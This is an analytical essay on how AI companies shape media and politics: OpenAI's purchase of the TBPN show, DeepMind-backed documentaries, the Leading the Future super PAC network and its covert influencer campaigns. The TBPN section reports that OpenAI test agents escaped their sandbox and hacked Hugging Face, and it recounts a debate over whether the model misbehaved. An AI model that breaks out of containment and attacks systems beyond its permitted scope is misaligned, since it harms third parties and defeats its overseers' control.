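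A covenant in a contract is stronger than a press release because the other party can sue over a breach, but here the people with most reason to sue would be suing their employer. Public accounts of the covenant mention guests, programming and editorial decisions, but not who would rule on a dispute, how long the protection lasts, or whether OpenAI may cut the budget or replace a host whose opinions it dislikes.

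The Decoder argued that the promises contradict each other, since OpenAI pays the salaries, sets the structure and can replace the staff. This goes a little too far, because every newspaper owner has those powers and some leave their editors alone. Researchers have studied how often that happens in older media. This deal is unusual because of whom the hosts report to.

That person is Lehane, whose job is to win support for OpenAI from governments and the public. Axios gave his title as chief global affairs officer, and Net Influencer gave it as chief political and policy officer. He dealt with scandals for Bill Clinton's White House and later ran Airbnb's policy campaigns, and reporters have linked him to the super PAC Leading the Future. A newspaper editor usually answers to a publisher who profits when people buy the paper, whereas Lehane succeeds when people think well of OpenAI.

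He told Semafor that the more people understand the show to be independent, "the more effective it's going to be". This is a good answer, because viewers would soon tire of a mouthpiece, which gives OpenAI a selfish reason to keep its word. That reason holds on most days, when criticism does the company little harm and makes the hosts more credible, but it is weakest in a crisis, when OpenAI would benefit most from a sympathetic programme.

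The hosts also have a second job in marketing. Simo wrote that their marketing ideas had impressed her and that she couldn't wait to use their talent "outside of the show". The Information described them as becoming in-house marketing strategists while they continue to broadcast. The marketing work may compromise them more than the reporting line does. A host who has helped plan a product launch will find it hard to tell viewers that the product is poor, and may know things about it that he isn't free to mention. The covenant, as its parties describe it, protects the hosts from interference by OpenAI's managers but doesn't address the hosts' own stake in a campaign they worked on.

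Some critics thought TBPN had little independence to lose. PPC Land, a marketing news site, called the show's independence "largely untested" before the sale, and credited the point to a writer at Defector, which had published a scathing article about the deal. Executives who were less willing to speak to newspapers went on TBPN because they expected a friendly reception. On the day of the sale, Coogan told viewers that he had known Altman for about 13 years and that Altman had invested in his first company. Hays said in the announcement that he and Coogan had sometimes criticised the industry, but that OpenAI's openness to feedback had impressed them. He looked forward to "moving from commentary to real impact". If the critics are right, OpenAI bought a show that already suited it, much as a16z looked for podcasts that fitted its views.

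The fullest defence of the purchase is *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing* (Hunt, 2026). Hunt was an interested party, as a vice-president of HubSpot, which owns several media brands besides The Hustle. He argued that the buyer in such a deal is paying for the audience's trust, so an owner who spoils it has wasted the money. He thinks ownership is irrelevant if the owner protects quality and hires people who know the business, because "the audience doesn't care who signs the checks". He may be right that audiences don't care, but that doesn't make the content accurate, and they might not have noticed a bias. Hunt wasn't sure the deal would work. He pointed out that TBPN's audience is small, and that branded content, the usual way to profit from such an audience, makes independence hard to sustain.

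### Advertisers, guests and staff since April

TBPN still carried advertising in late summer. On 22 July the hosts read out advertisements for Shopify, Railway and other companies between news items, and the show notes listed eleven sponsors. *More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face, SpaceX SPV Investors Get Rugged*, a half-hour digest from 6 August, came with a list of ten. OpenAI may have been honouring existing contracts.

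By July, TBPN's list of sponsors was much shorter, with eleven names. The part of its list from early March, before the sale, that runs from the New York Stock Exchange to Vibe has twelve sponsors, and only four of them remained in July. Google's Gemini, a direct competitor of ChatGPT, was also missing, although Net Influencer reported that it was a sponsor at the time of the sale. One of the eleven was Codex, OpenAI's own tool for writing software. A listener who read the notes would have taken OpenAI, which owned the programme, for one of several advertisers.

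Sponsors also appear as guests. The financial software company Ramp was first on the July list of sponsors, and one of its directors came on that day to announce a new product. Around the start of September, the hosts broadcast from a conference held by CrowdStrike, a security company that also sponsors the show, and interviewed its chief executive about its new products, according to the listing beside TBPN's *Meta Settles Addiction Suits, Tim Cook Signs Off After 15 Years*. Such conflicts are common on business shows and have nothing to do with OpenAI. Ending the advertising would remove them but make the show entirely dependent on OpenAI's money.

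Axios had wondered in April whether OpenAI's competitors would still agree to appear on TBPN, and some did. Guests in the episodes released between 13 July and 15 August included Amjad Masad, whose company Replit competes with OpenAI's Codex, and Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD. No episode title names the chief executive of Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI as a guest, but these executives are rarely available, and one month is too short to show that they are staying away. The hosts also talked to people with no stake in OpenAI's success, including the economist Tyler Cowen and the Apple commentator John Gruber.

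Coogan and Hays still present the show, and OpenAI has given at least one of their colleagues other work. On 19 May the company's training arm streamed *On the Air with AI*, a behind-the-scenes look at TBPN with Tyler Cosgrove, a co-host who also builds the show's software. The video is in OpenAI's library alongside lessons on AI for journalists. A talk about production methods is harmless enough, but the parent company is using the show's staff to encourage other newsrooms to adopt AI.

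### The break-in at Hugging Face

A better test of independence came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions turned off, and the models escaped the closed environment meant to contain them.

In TBPN's *HackingFace, White House $5B AI Science Bet, Travis Kalanick Joins* (2026), the episode of 22 July, the hosts opened with a spoof song in which the heads of AI companies beg Washington to regulate them, then spent about 16 minutes on the break-in. They said outright that an OpenAI test had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. They dwelt on the embarrassing detail that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because the leading American ones misclassified its requests as an attack and refused to help. They also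 read out criticism from Nikesh Arora, the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said OpenAI might have avoided the escape if it had first used its models to look for holes in its own systems.

Most of the segment was an argument about whether the model had misbehaved. One speaker, whom the others called Tyler, stressed that the model's instructions were to find and use security flaws, so it had done roughly what it was told, but in the wrong place. A host replied that a cage fighter may punch his opponent but not the referee, and that the model had broken the spirit of the test. Both pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI had seen the full prompt. They really disagreed, and the host, who judged the model more harshly, got as much time as Tyler.

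They spent much less time on whether OpenAI had misbehaved. Apart from Arora's comments and a remark that an airtight sandbox would be valuable, they hardly discussed who had approved the test or why the containment failed. Four of that day's five guests had come to talk about their own companies, and the fifth about old Porsches. During the discussion, a host said that OpenAI's finished products are very cautious and described Codex taking great care over sending him a text message. During the segment and the 20 minutes after it, nobody mentioned that OpenAI owned the show. Later in the same half-hour, a host gave viewers the good advice to look up a venture capitalist's investments before weighing his opinions on AI, which applied equally to the host's own opinions.

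Other journalists soon turned to OpenAI's conduct. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details of the attack, whose exact date neither company had disclosed. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the company was still investigating. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that the victim had published much more than OpenAI, the company responsible. TBPN returned to the subject on 6 August and spent about eight and a half minutes on OpenAI's fuller account.

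The titles TBPN gave its digests show a similar mixture. It titled the one on the break-in "AI Agents Hack Hugging Face", without saying whose agents they were, but named OpenAI in the title of a follow-up two weeks later. Between 13 July and 15 August, TBPN named the company in seven digest titles, three of them about the break-in or Apple's lawsuit against the company. TBPN opened its 13 July episode with about 25 minutes on the lawsuit, and Mark Gurman, the reporter who broke the story, was a guest that day. The show does report bad news about its owner, though it isn't possible to tell from titles how hard the hosts pressed.

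California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a harder test. The state sued on 16 November, and ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) quoted the attorney general's allegation that the company had "endangered the public". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating after the Hugging Face attack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. Coogan and Hays are now OpenAI employees. Companies commonly tell their staff not to discuss a pending case, and a careless sentence about OpenAI's security could be quoted in court. The covenant would have to override that caution for the hosts to cover this suit as freely as they covered Apple's.

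Nobody seems to have published measurements of how TBPN covered the suit or OpenAI in general. To test whether the sale affected the show, a researcher would need to compare its coverage of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before and after April 2026. If the hosts became gentler only with OpenAI, the sale would be the most likely cause. Comparing the show with a newspaper would not be enough, because it was friendly to technology companies long before the sale.

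### Google DeepMind's documentaries

Viewers of a live show can hear a host hesitate or change the subject, but they see a documentary only after someone has decided what to cut. Whoever has final cut, the right to approve the finished version, can remove a scene without the audience knowing it existed.

Greg Kohs directed the two best-known documentaries made inside an AI company, both about Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *AlphaGo* (2017) follows the March 2016 match in Seoul in which the laboratory's program of that name beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. *The Thinking Game*, which premiered at the Tribeca festival in New York in 2024, is a portrait of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory, and of AlphaFold, his team's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

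Kohs had remarkable access, filming *The Thinking Game* over five years. He was there when the AlphaFold team won a scientific competition in 2018 with predictions too inaccurate to be of much use to biologists, and when they succeeded two years later. In *AlphaGo* he shows the programmers nervous and evidently uncomfortable at Lee's distress. These scenes are among the best in either film, and a company that wanted only an advertisement would probably have cut some of them.

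The contracts for the two films are not public, so outsiders can't tell how Kohs and the company divided the costs or who controlled the final edit. DeepMind has shown its interest in the films by releasing both for free on its YouTube channel, *AlphaGo* in 2020 and *The Thinking Game* in November 2025. *AlphaGo* has had tens of millions of views there, and by early 2026 *The Thinking Game* had passed 200 million, more than TBPN could reach in years of broadcasting. YouTube counts people who stop watching long before the end, and can count some who are shown the video as an advertisement, so far fewer people must have watched the whole film.

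Kohs built *AlphaGo* as a sporting drama, and reviewers took it as one. John DeFore of The Hollywood Reporter found it an involving film about a sporting rivalry, with AI as the twist. The drama depends on sympathy for Lee, so the audience feels a loss when the machine wins, but it is one man's loss in a board game. Kohs pays little attention to what might happen if similar systems took over work people do for a living, or if one went wrong and nobody could correct it.

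*The Thinking Game* includes more about danger. In it, Hassabis says that "move fast and break things", an old Silicon Valley motto, is exactly the wrong way to build the most powerful systems his company hopes to make, because people may not be able to repair the damage afterwards. But the warning comes from the film's hero and makes him more admirable. Viewers learn that Hassabis intends to be careful, but learn little about how anyone outside Google could check that he is, or what would happen if his employer wanted to go faster. No one in the film argues at length that the laboratory should not be building such systems at all.

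A company can get a film it likes without having final cut, by choosing which film-makers to admit. Kohs had already made an affectionate film about DeepMind when he began the second one, and a director known for exposing companies would have been much less likely to get five years of access. Once admitted, a film-maker knows he needs the company's permission to come back, and he may also come to like the people he films. None of this shows that Kohs altered any scene to please DeepMind, and he may have admired what he saw.

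Defenders of such films can reply that nobody else could have made them. No outsider knew in 2018 that AlphaFold would succeed, and a journalist who asked to film the team after it succeeded would have missed the years of failure. That is a strong argument for giving a film crew early access, and the footage will be valuable to historians, but it doesn't justify letting the company approve the edit. A laboratory can give the crew access, check the film for trade secrets and leave every other decision to the director. If that was DeepMind's arrangement, the company would benefit from publishing the terms.

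### A film made from outside

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is an independently financed film about the same industry. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed it, and Focus Features, a Hollywood distributor, released it in American cinemas in March 2026. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know whether he should be afraid for his child. He interviewed Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and people who think those three are endangering everyone, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

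The executives could refuse to take part, but they could not decide who would appear after them or what that person would say. This independence meant less access. Roher had conversations with the heads of the companies, while Kohs spent years with the people who do the work, and *The AI Doc* has nothing like his scenes of the AlphaFold team at a loss. Some reviewers thought Roher let the executives off too lightly, even though no AI company was paying him. He too needed their consent to film them.

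His film shows that heads of AI companies will give interviews to a director they don't employ, even when their fiercest critics also appear in the film. So the claim that only a company can provide access holds for its laboratory but not for interviews with the people who run it.

### Fiction and warnings

Google has also paid for fiction. In 2025, it and Range Media Partners, a Hollywood management and production company, announced AI on Screen, a programme of short films about people's relationships with AI. Google's representatives said that films about AI had mostly been dystopian and that they wanted to encourage other stories. Michael Keaton directed and stars in one of the first two, *Sweetwater*, as a man who returns to his childhood home and finds an AI hologram of his dead mother. In the other, *Lucid*, a couple try to escape their stifling life with a device that lets them share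 a dream.

Neither premise sounds like an advertisement, and a story about a hologram of a dead parent could easily be disturbing. Google exerts its influence mainly through commissioning. A writer whose script ends with the machines in charge can tell from the announcement that it doesn't suit the programme. Google did at least state its purpose publicly, but whether someone who comes across *Sweetwater* on its own will know that purpose depends on how prominently the credits explain it.

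OpenAI lent its tools and computing power to the producers of *Critterz*, an animated feature about forest creatures. They hoped to make the film in about nine months for less than $30 million and show it at Cannes in 2026. The film promotes AI through the way it was made rather than through its story, which has nothing to do with AI policy. A success would help persuade studios to buy OpenAI's tools.

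Some of what AI companies publish warns about AI's dangers. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a very long essay about how AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, entrench dictators or escape its makers' control. On TBPN, during the discussion of Hugging Face, a host read out a Microsoft employee's theory that the more people know about these models, the more they worry about safety. Warnings can make a company's managers look responsible, but they can also hurt the company. Amodei's warnings have given arguments to people who want to regulate his company and made him enemies among investors and officials who would rather he kept quiet.

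## How does Leading the Future turn donations into advertising?

The AI industry buys political advertising to reach people who don't choose to watch podcasts and documentaries, most of it through Leading the Future and the groups around it. Four people gave about 99 per cent of the money that the network's super PACs have disclosed.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Leading the Future registered as a super PAC on 15 August 2025. A week later a16z gave it $25 million, and on 12 September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, added $100,000. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), attributes half of a16z's gift to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz. The two men gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026,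 according to *Leading the Future*, a profile of the network in Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed.

These gifts come to $75.1 million, but larger totals have been reported. The group said in 2025 that it had raised $100 million, but the super PAC had received about half of that by then, so the figure must have included promises or money for its nonprofit. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that by spring 2026 the group was claiming more than $140 million for the whole network. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, which doesn't have to publish its donors, so outsiders can't check. Campaign Legal Center (2026), an election-spending watchdog, gave a total of more than $125 million in a complaint to the FEC. The gifts it listed reach that sum only because it counted a16z's $50 million twice, under the firm's name and again under its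 founders'.

Leading the Future sends money to two other super PACs rather than buying advertisements for or against candidates itself. Think Big supports Democrats, and American Mission supports Republicans. Each received $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Axios reported a further $10 million for each in the second quarter. Another $3 million went to a Florida state committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor.

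The two arms, Think Big and American Mission, have almost identical mission statements, and the same people run them. Britney Gonzalez is treasurer of both Leading the Future and American Mission, while Josh Vlasto, who leads the network with Zac Moffatt, is treasurer of Think Big. Because the arms are separate, a Democrat whom Think Big supports doesn't have to explain why the same committee also advertises for Republicans. Each arm has also raised a little money of its own. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and American Mission received $250,000 from a company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir.

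| Organisation | Type | Role | Spending on federal candidates by 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects donations and passes them on | None |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Supports or opposes Democrats | $18.5 million |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Supports Republicans | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Supports candidates who favour data centres | $2.5 million |
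| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Advertises on issues | Not reported |

According to Citation Needed's figures from FEC records, the network spent $37.3 million across 50 races, about half of what the donors had given. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats, and $8.2 million attacking one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York. It spent nothing against any Republican.

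### The cryptocurrency industry's example

Leading the Future copied its structure from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the group collects a very large sum, spends some of it on friendly candidates in both parties, and uses the rest to punish candidates who want stricter rules. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

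Such a defeat can influence politicians who never face an attack themselves. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told The Texas Tribune that heavy spending by an industry may leave policymakers "afraid of making them angry". If he is right, spending $8 million on one of 435 House seats could be worthwhile, because a senator might drop a bill for fear of the same treatment without the industry spending any more.

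Fairshake also needs to look as if it usually wins. After the November 2026 elections, a spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White, who has long criticised the cryptocurrency industry, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had backed losers, and Brown returned to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him. The overall win rate therefore gives lawmakers more reason to fear Fairshake than White's count does.

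The two networks share people as well as methods. Vlasto was previously Fairshake's main spokesman. Obsolete quoted Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode AI, as saying that Chris Lehane "effectively created" Fairshake and helped run it while working for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Lehane is now an OpenAI executive who oversees TBPN, and still sits on Coinbase's board.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI donors in general were following the cryptocurrency industry's example, and counted more than $180 million in donations to political groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, which supports the opposite side.

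### Payments through new companies

Super PACs must tell the FEC whom they pay. The Campaign Legal Center complained on 5 May 2026 that Think Big and American Mission were breaking this rule. Think Big had reported paying 96.8 per cent of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had reported paying 94.4 per cent, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

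Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and give a mail centre in Nevada as their address. Neither has a website. The watchdog found no clients for Lantern other than Think Big, and none for Summit Ridge other than American Mission and its Florida namesake. Yet the super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from them, including television advertising and text messages and, from Lantern, polling and direct mail.

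A committee doesn't always have to name its subcontractors. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said that the campaign could report only its main media company. The FEC relied on the fact that the company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions. It infers that they exist only to pass money to the firms that do the work, and argues that the super PACs should have disclosed those firms' names.

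The dates, addresses and percentages, which come from public records, make the inference plausible. Two independent businesses would be unlikely to start on the same day and each serve a single network, although a new company may well begin with one client and a contractor may hire others to do most of a job. The records don't show who owns the companies or where the money went next.

The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with the law, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026). Their position has some support at the FEC, where three commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, the renamed committee of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The three argued that a committee must disclose whom its contractor pays only when the contractor is a mere conduit for someone else. The Campaign Legal Center calls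 that reading legally flawed, but the FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, so three of its six commissioners can block one.

The payments continued after the complaint. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation for The Intercept. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

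This arrangement conceals who makes the advertisements but not who pays for them. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that political consultants might not want the public to know they work against AI regulation, or for both parties at once, but it has no direct evidence of either motive. Secrecy about contractors also makes the ban on coordinating with candidates harder to enforce, because one way to detect coordination is to find a consultant who works for both the candidate and the outside group.

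### Build American AI's issue campaigns

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, tries to change people's opinions about policies. When it launched in October 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios that it would promote what AI offers "workers and communities" and challenge what they called misinformation from ideological groups. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026.

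A $10 million campaign for preemption followed in November, and the group was ready to criticise politicians who preferred state rules. Its director, Nathan Leamer, believed advertising would work better if it focused on reviving American manufacturing or on tools that help consumers, according to a Politico report that the Campaign Legal Center cited. That is a sensible way to sell an unfamiliar policy, but preemption concerns who may regulate AI, and a viewer could agree that AI will bring back factories and still want their own state to regulate it.

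In August 2026 the group turned to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need. They use a great deal of electricity, and many communities had begun to oppose them. Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin first, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The money was for advertising, research and local organising, and the group intended to expand the campaign as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027. (It has also paid social media influencers, who didn't always say who was behind the message.)

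The data-centre campaign conceded more to opponents than the campaign for preemption did. Build American AI said that new centres must benefit communities first, and praised Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, for making companies pay for the infrastructure they use. Abbott had also paused new approvals to connect to the power grid until the state finished an audit. By praising him, Build American AI accepted that states may set conditions on data centres.

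Along with this campaign, the nonprofit announced Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who share its views on data centres. The super PAC began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.51 million, all supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Transformer. Transformer's tracker covers the super PAC's income only up to 30 September, when it had none, so it doesn't show who paid for the advertisements. If Build American AI did, the super PAC will have to disclose that, but the nonprofit will not have to name its own donors.

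American Mission also supported Graham. Citation Needed puts the network's total spending on Graham at $5.2 million, more than it spent on anyone except Bores. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives two lower figures from just after the election: $3.2 million from FEC records and $4.8 million from press reports. Graham lost, as did the network's candidates in the other two competitive general-election races that Gage lists.

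### Candidate advertisements that leave out AI

Most of the network's candidate advertising doesn't mention AI. Before the Texas Republican primaries in March 2026, American Mission ran a television spot for Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC. The spot called him a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". Its closest reference to AI was to his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Another spot promised that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

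The sums were large for contests of this kind. American Mission spent about $747,000 on Gober by late February and paid for nearly half of all the advertising supporting him. It spent about $511,000 on Steinmann. Both won their nominations. Tom Sell, a Lubbock businessman, came first in another primary but did not win outright. American Mission spent nothing on him in the first round, then about $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff.

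The Texas Tribune connects the lack of references to AI in the advertisements with polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and didn't want data centres nearby. AI safety groups' super PACs in Texas have names such as Defending Our Values, and many of their advertisements don't mention AI either.

An ad telling Republicans that Gober supports Trump can't persuade anyone that AI is good for the public, because it doesn't mention AI. The claim is true, and a super PAC is free to choose whatever message will win. A voter who sees the name American Mission on the screen has to find its FEC filings, and then Leading the Future's, to learn that a16z's founders and the Brockmans paid for the ad.

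The advertisements may not have changed the candidates' opinions either. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the groups choose candidates who already agree with them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," he said. The network may still have helped Gober and the others win their nominations.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has its own political groups and concentrates on state politics. One of them spent more than $1.2 million on primaries in Texas, where Meta owns data centres. These included races for the state legislature, which expected to debate data centres in 2027. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an unsigned tracker, recorded $1.6 million in spending by Meta's groups up to 6 March 2026 and $11.3 million by Leading the Future's network. Those figures stop eight months before the election, so they are only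 a rough guide to scale. A million dollars also goes much further in a race for a state legislature than in one for Congress, because state campaigns are cheaper.

### The New York 12th District primary

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in New York City, he became Leading the Future's most important target. The New York Times wrote that the group was "trying to make an example of him", a passage the Campaign Legal Center quoted in its complaint.

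Bores was a good choice for that purpose. He had helped pass the kind of state law that the network wants Congress to override, and in Washington he could have argued against overriding it. His district is also so Democratic that the winner of the June primary was almost certain to win the seat.

Some of Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use. Bores has said he left because of Palantir's immigration work. The charge could hurt him with Democratic voters in Manhattan, but it was an odd one for this network to make, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of its donors. It was also unrelated to the network's reason for opposing Bores.

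Published figures for the race range from $2.4 million to $21.3 million, and they cover different spending. The Campaign Legal Center's $2.4 million covers attacks on Bores up to about the end of April. Citation Needed's $8.2 million covers the whole campaign against him, so about 70 per cent of that money was spent in the last two months. Think Big's spending was still modest in March, when Transformer recorded payments of $256,692 and $83,799 on the 16th and $79,641 on the 27th.

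Sledge's $21.3 million figure combines spending for and against Bores by Leading the Future and Public First, the rival network that supports AI regulation. It is more than 40 per cent of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries across the country. Subtracting the $8.2 million Think Big spent against Bores leaves about $13.1 million in support of him.

Other records fit that estimate. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, had spent nearly $470,000 supporting Bores by its first-quarter report. In the second quarter it received $3.3 million from a related super PAC and nearly $10 million from Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. It had only about $1.3 million left at the end of June. Bores also had help from outside the two networks, including from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Sledge's total doesn't include Larsen's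 group.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, even though the groups supporting him had spent at least 1.5 times as much as Think Big spent against him, so the result can't show that the industry simply bought the seat. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had reason to look for a consolation after losing, but the attacks certainly attracted attention, since they drew more than $13 million to his defence.

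### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

In a statement of 1 June 2026, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future personally, and that OpenAI neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". It also said that no outside political group represents its views, and criticised tactics such as astroturfing.

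FEC records partly support this, listing Greg and Anna Brockman among the donors but not OpenAI. Greg Brockman's entry gives his employer and position, as federal law requires for any large individual donor, but that doesn't make his gift the company's.

OpenAI's leaders were also reportedly involved in the group's beginnings. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman, Lehane and Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. WIRED wrote that Lehane "helped set up" the group. Lehane told the magazine that he was not involved in the group's daily operations or decisions and had given it no feedback since its launch. Obsolete, a newsletter very critical of OpenAI, collected these reports.

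Two further pieces of evidence are harder to interpret. Brockman told WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which suggests that he didn't keep his politics entirely separate from his work. In June, Leamer of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter at Transformer, a publication about AI policy. OpenAI denied it. Leamer was in a position to know who funded his organisation, but he may have been saying "OpenAI" to mean Brockman, its president. The nonprofit's donor list, which could settle the matter, is private.

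Many people in Washington don't distinguish between Leading the Future and OpenAI. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy there, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because the company's executives fund it. In response to this sort of claim, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon said that the group and the company's policy staff have "entirely opposite views on certain issues". Both may be right. Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter, pointed out that when a gift is personal, the company can disown it or take credit for it as convenient.

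OpenAI's denial is therefore believable about who pays and who gives orders, but it doesn't settle how much influence OpenAI's leaders have. Brockman and his wife supplied a third of the super PACs' disclosed money, so the group would have had good reason to listen if he had objected to its methods. He said in a May interview that he didn't agree with all of its spending decisions, but it is not known whether he tried to change any of them.

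OpenAI employees objected to the gift, and some saw it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, and told the New York Times in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff the company's statement before its release, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Ten days later, Brockman told staff in a company Slack message that he felt terrible that Leading the Future had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

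The public learned of this only on 30 September, when the New York Times published the message. In July a group of OpenAI employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's change of mind, and Lovely, who also writes Obsolete, reached a similar conclusion from internal messages. Brockman's message also suggests that pressure played a part, though he didn't say that his staff had persuaded him the gift was wrong. The Brockmans and Leading the Future declined to comment.

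The second gift would have brought the Brockmans' total to $50 million, the same as that of a16z's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz. Without it, the founders have supplied about two thirds of the money that the network's super PACs have disclosed.

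## Which campaigns hid who was paying?

Leading the Future's election advertisements show a committee's name on the screen. Reporters have linked the same network to four campaigns that disclosed less about who was paying: paid posts by influencers, a list of supporters, a news site and a pair of anonymous accounts. The evidence about who paid is good for the posts and the list, partial for the news site and weak for the accounts.

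### Paid posts about China

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, offered influencers money to talk about AI. The offer reached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers the influencer business, and she described the campaign in WIRED in May 2026. According to her account, quoted in Obsolete, marketing agencies offered creators sums such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. An employee of SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the goal was to subtly shift public debate by persuading Americans that Chinese progress in AI endangered their safety and well-being.

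According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, a summary of the WIRED article, the campaign began with influencers making ordinary posts about family routines or productivity that also praised American AI. One filmed herself outdoors in front of an American flag, explaining how AI helped her and why the country should keep its lead. In the second phase, the agencies asked for direct warnings about what China could do to jobs, privacy and national security. They suggested scripts in which a creator might mention the race with China while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to make their posts political.

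Some of the early posts carried an advertising label but didn't make clear who had paid. Viewers who saw the label would know that a mother had been paid to praise AI, but they would probably guess that a company selling an app had paid her. They would have no reason to think of a political group whose sister committees were spending millions on congressional elections.

Build American AI's sponsorship of this campaign is well established, because someone at the agency described the work to a reporter who had received an offer herself. OpenAI told WIRED that it had given Build American AI no support, which doesn't contradict that account of the campaign. The donors who paid for the videos remain unknown.

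### Following the links

In November Model Republic published evidence of a longer operation, which its reporter Philip Dowdell had traced through links. Influencers on X who recommended an article often used a shortened link that passed through another address, mycreator.studio, before the article opened. That address carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, so whoever ran it could count the clicks each influencer produced. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links. Most had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns did, and the latest of these ended on 10 November.

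Dowdell attributes the system to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Many of the links led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the click, and none listed only a different source. In 2022, WIRED identified an older link address as the firm's, and links from that address were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. An archived copy of the firm's software from December 2023 contained its terms for creators, who earn fees for "conversions" such as clicks or sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links invited her followers to become paid influencers and gave them a referral link to Urban Legend.

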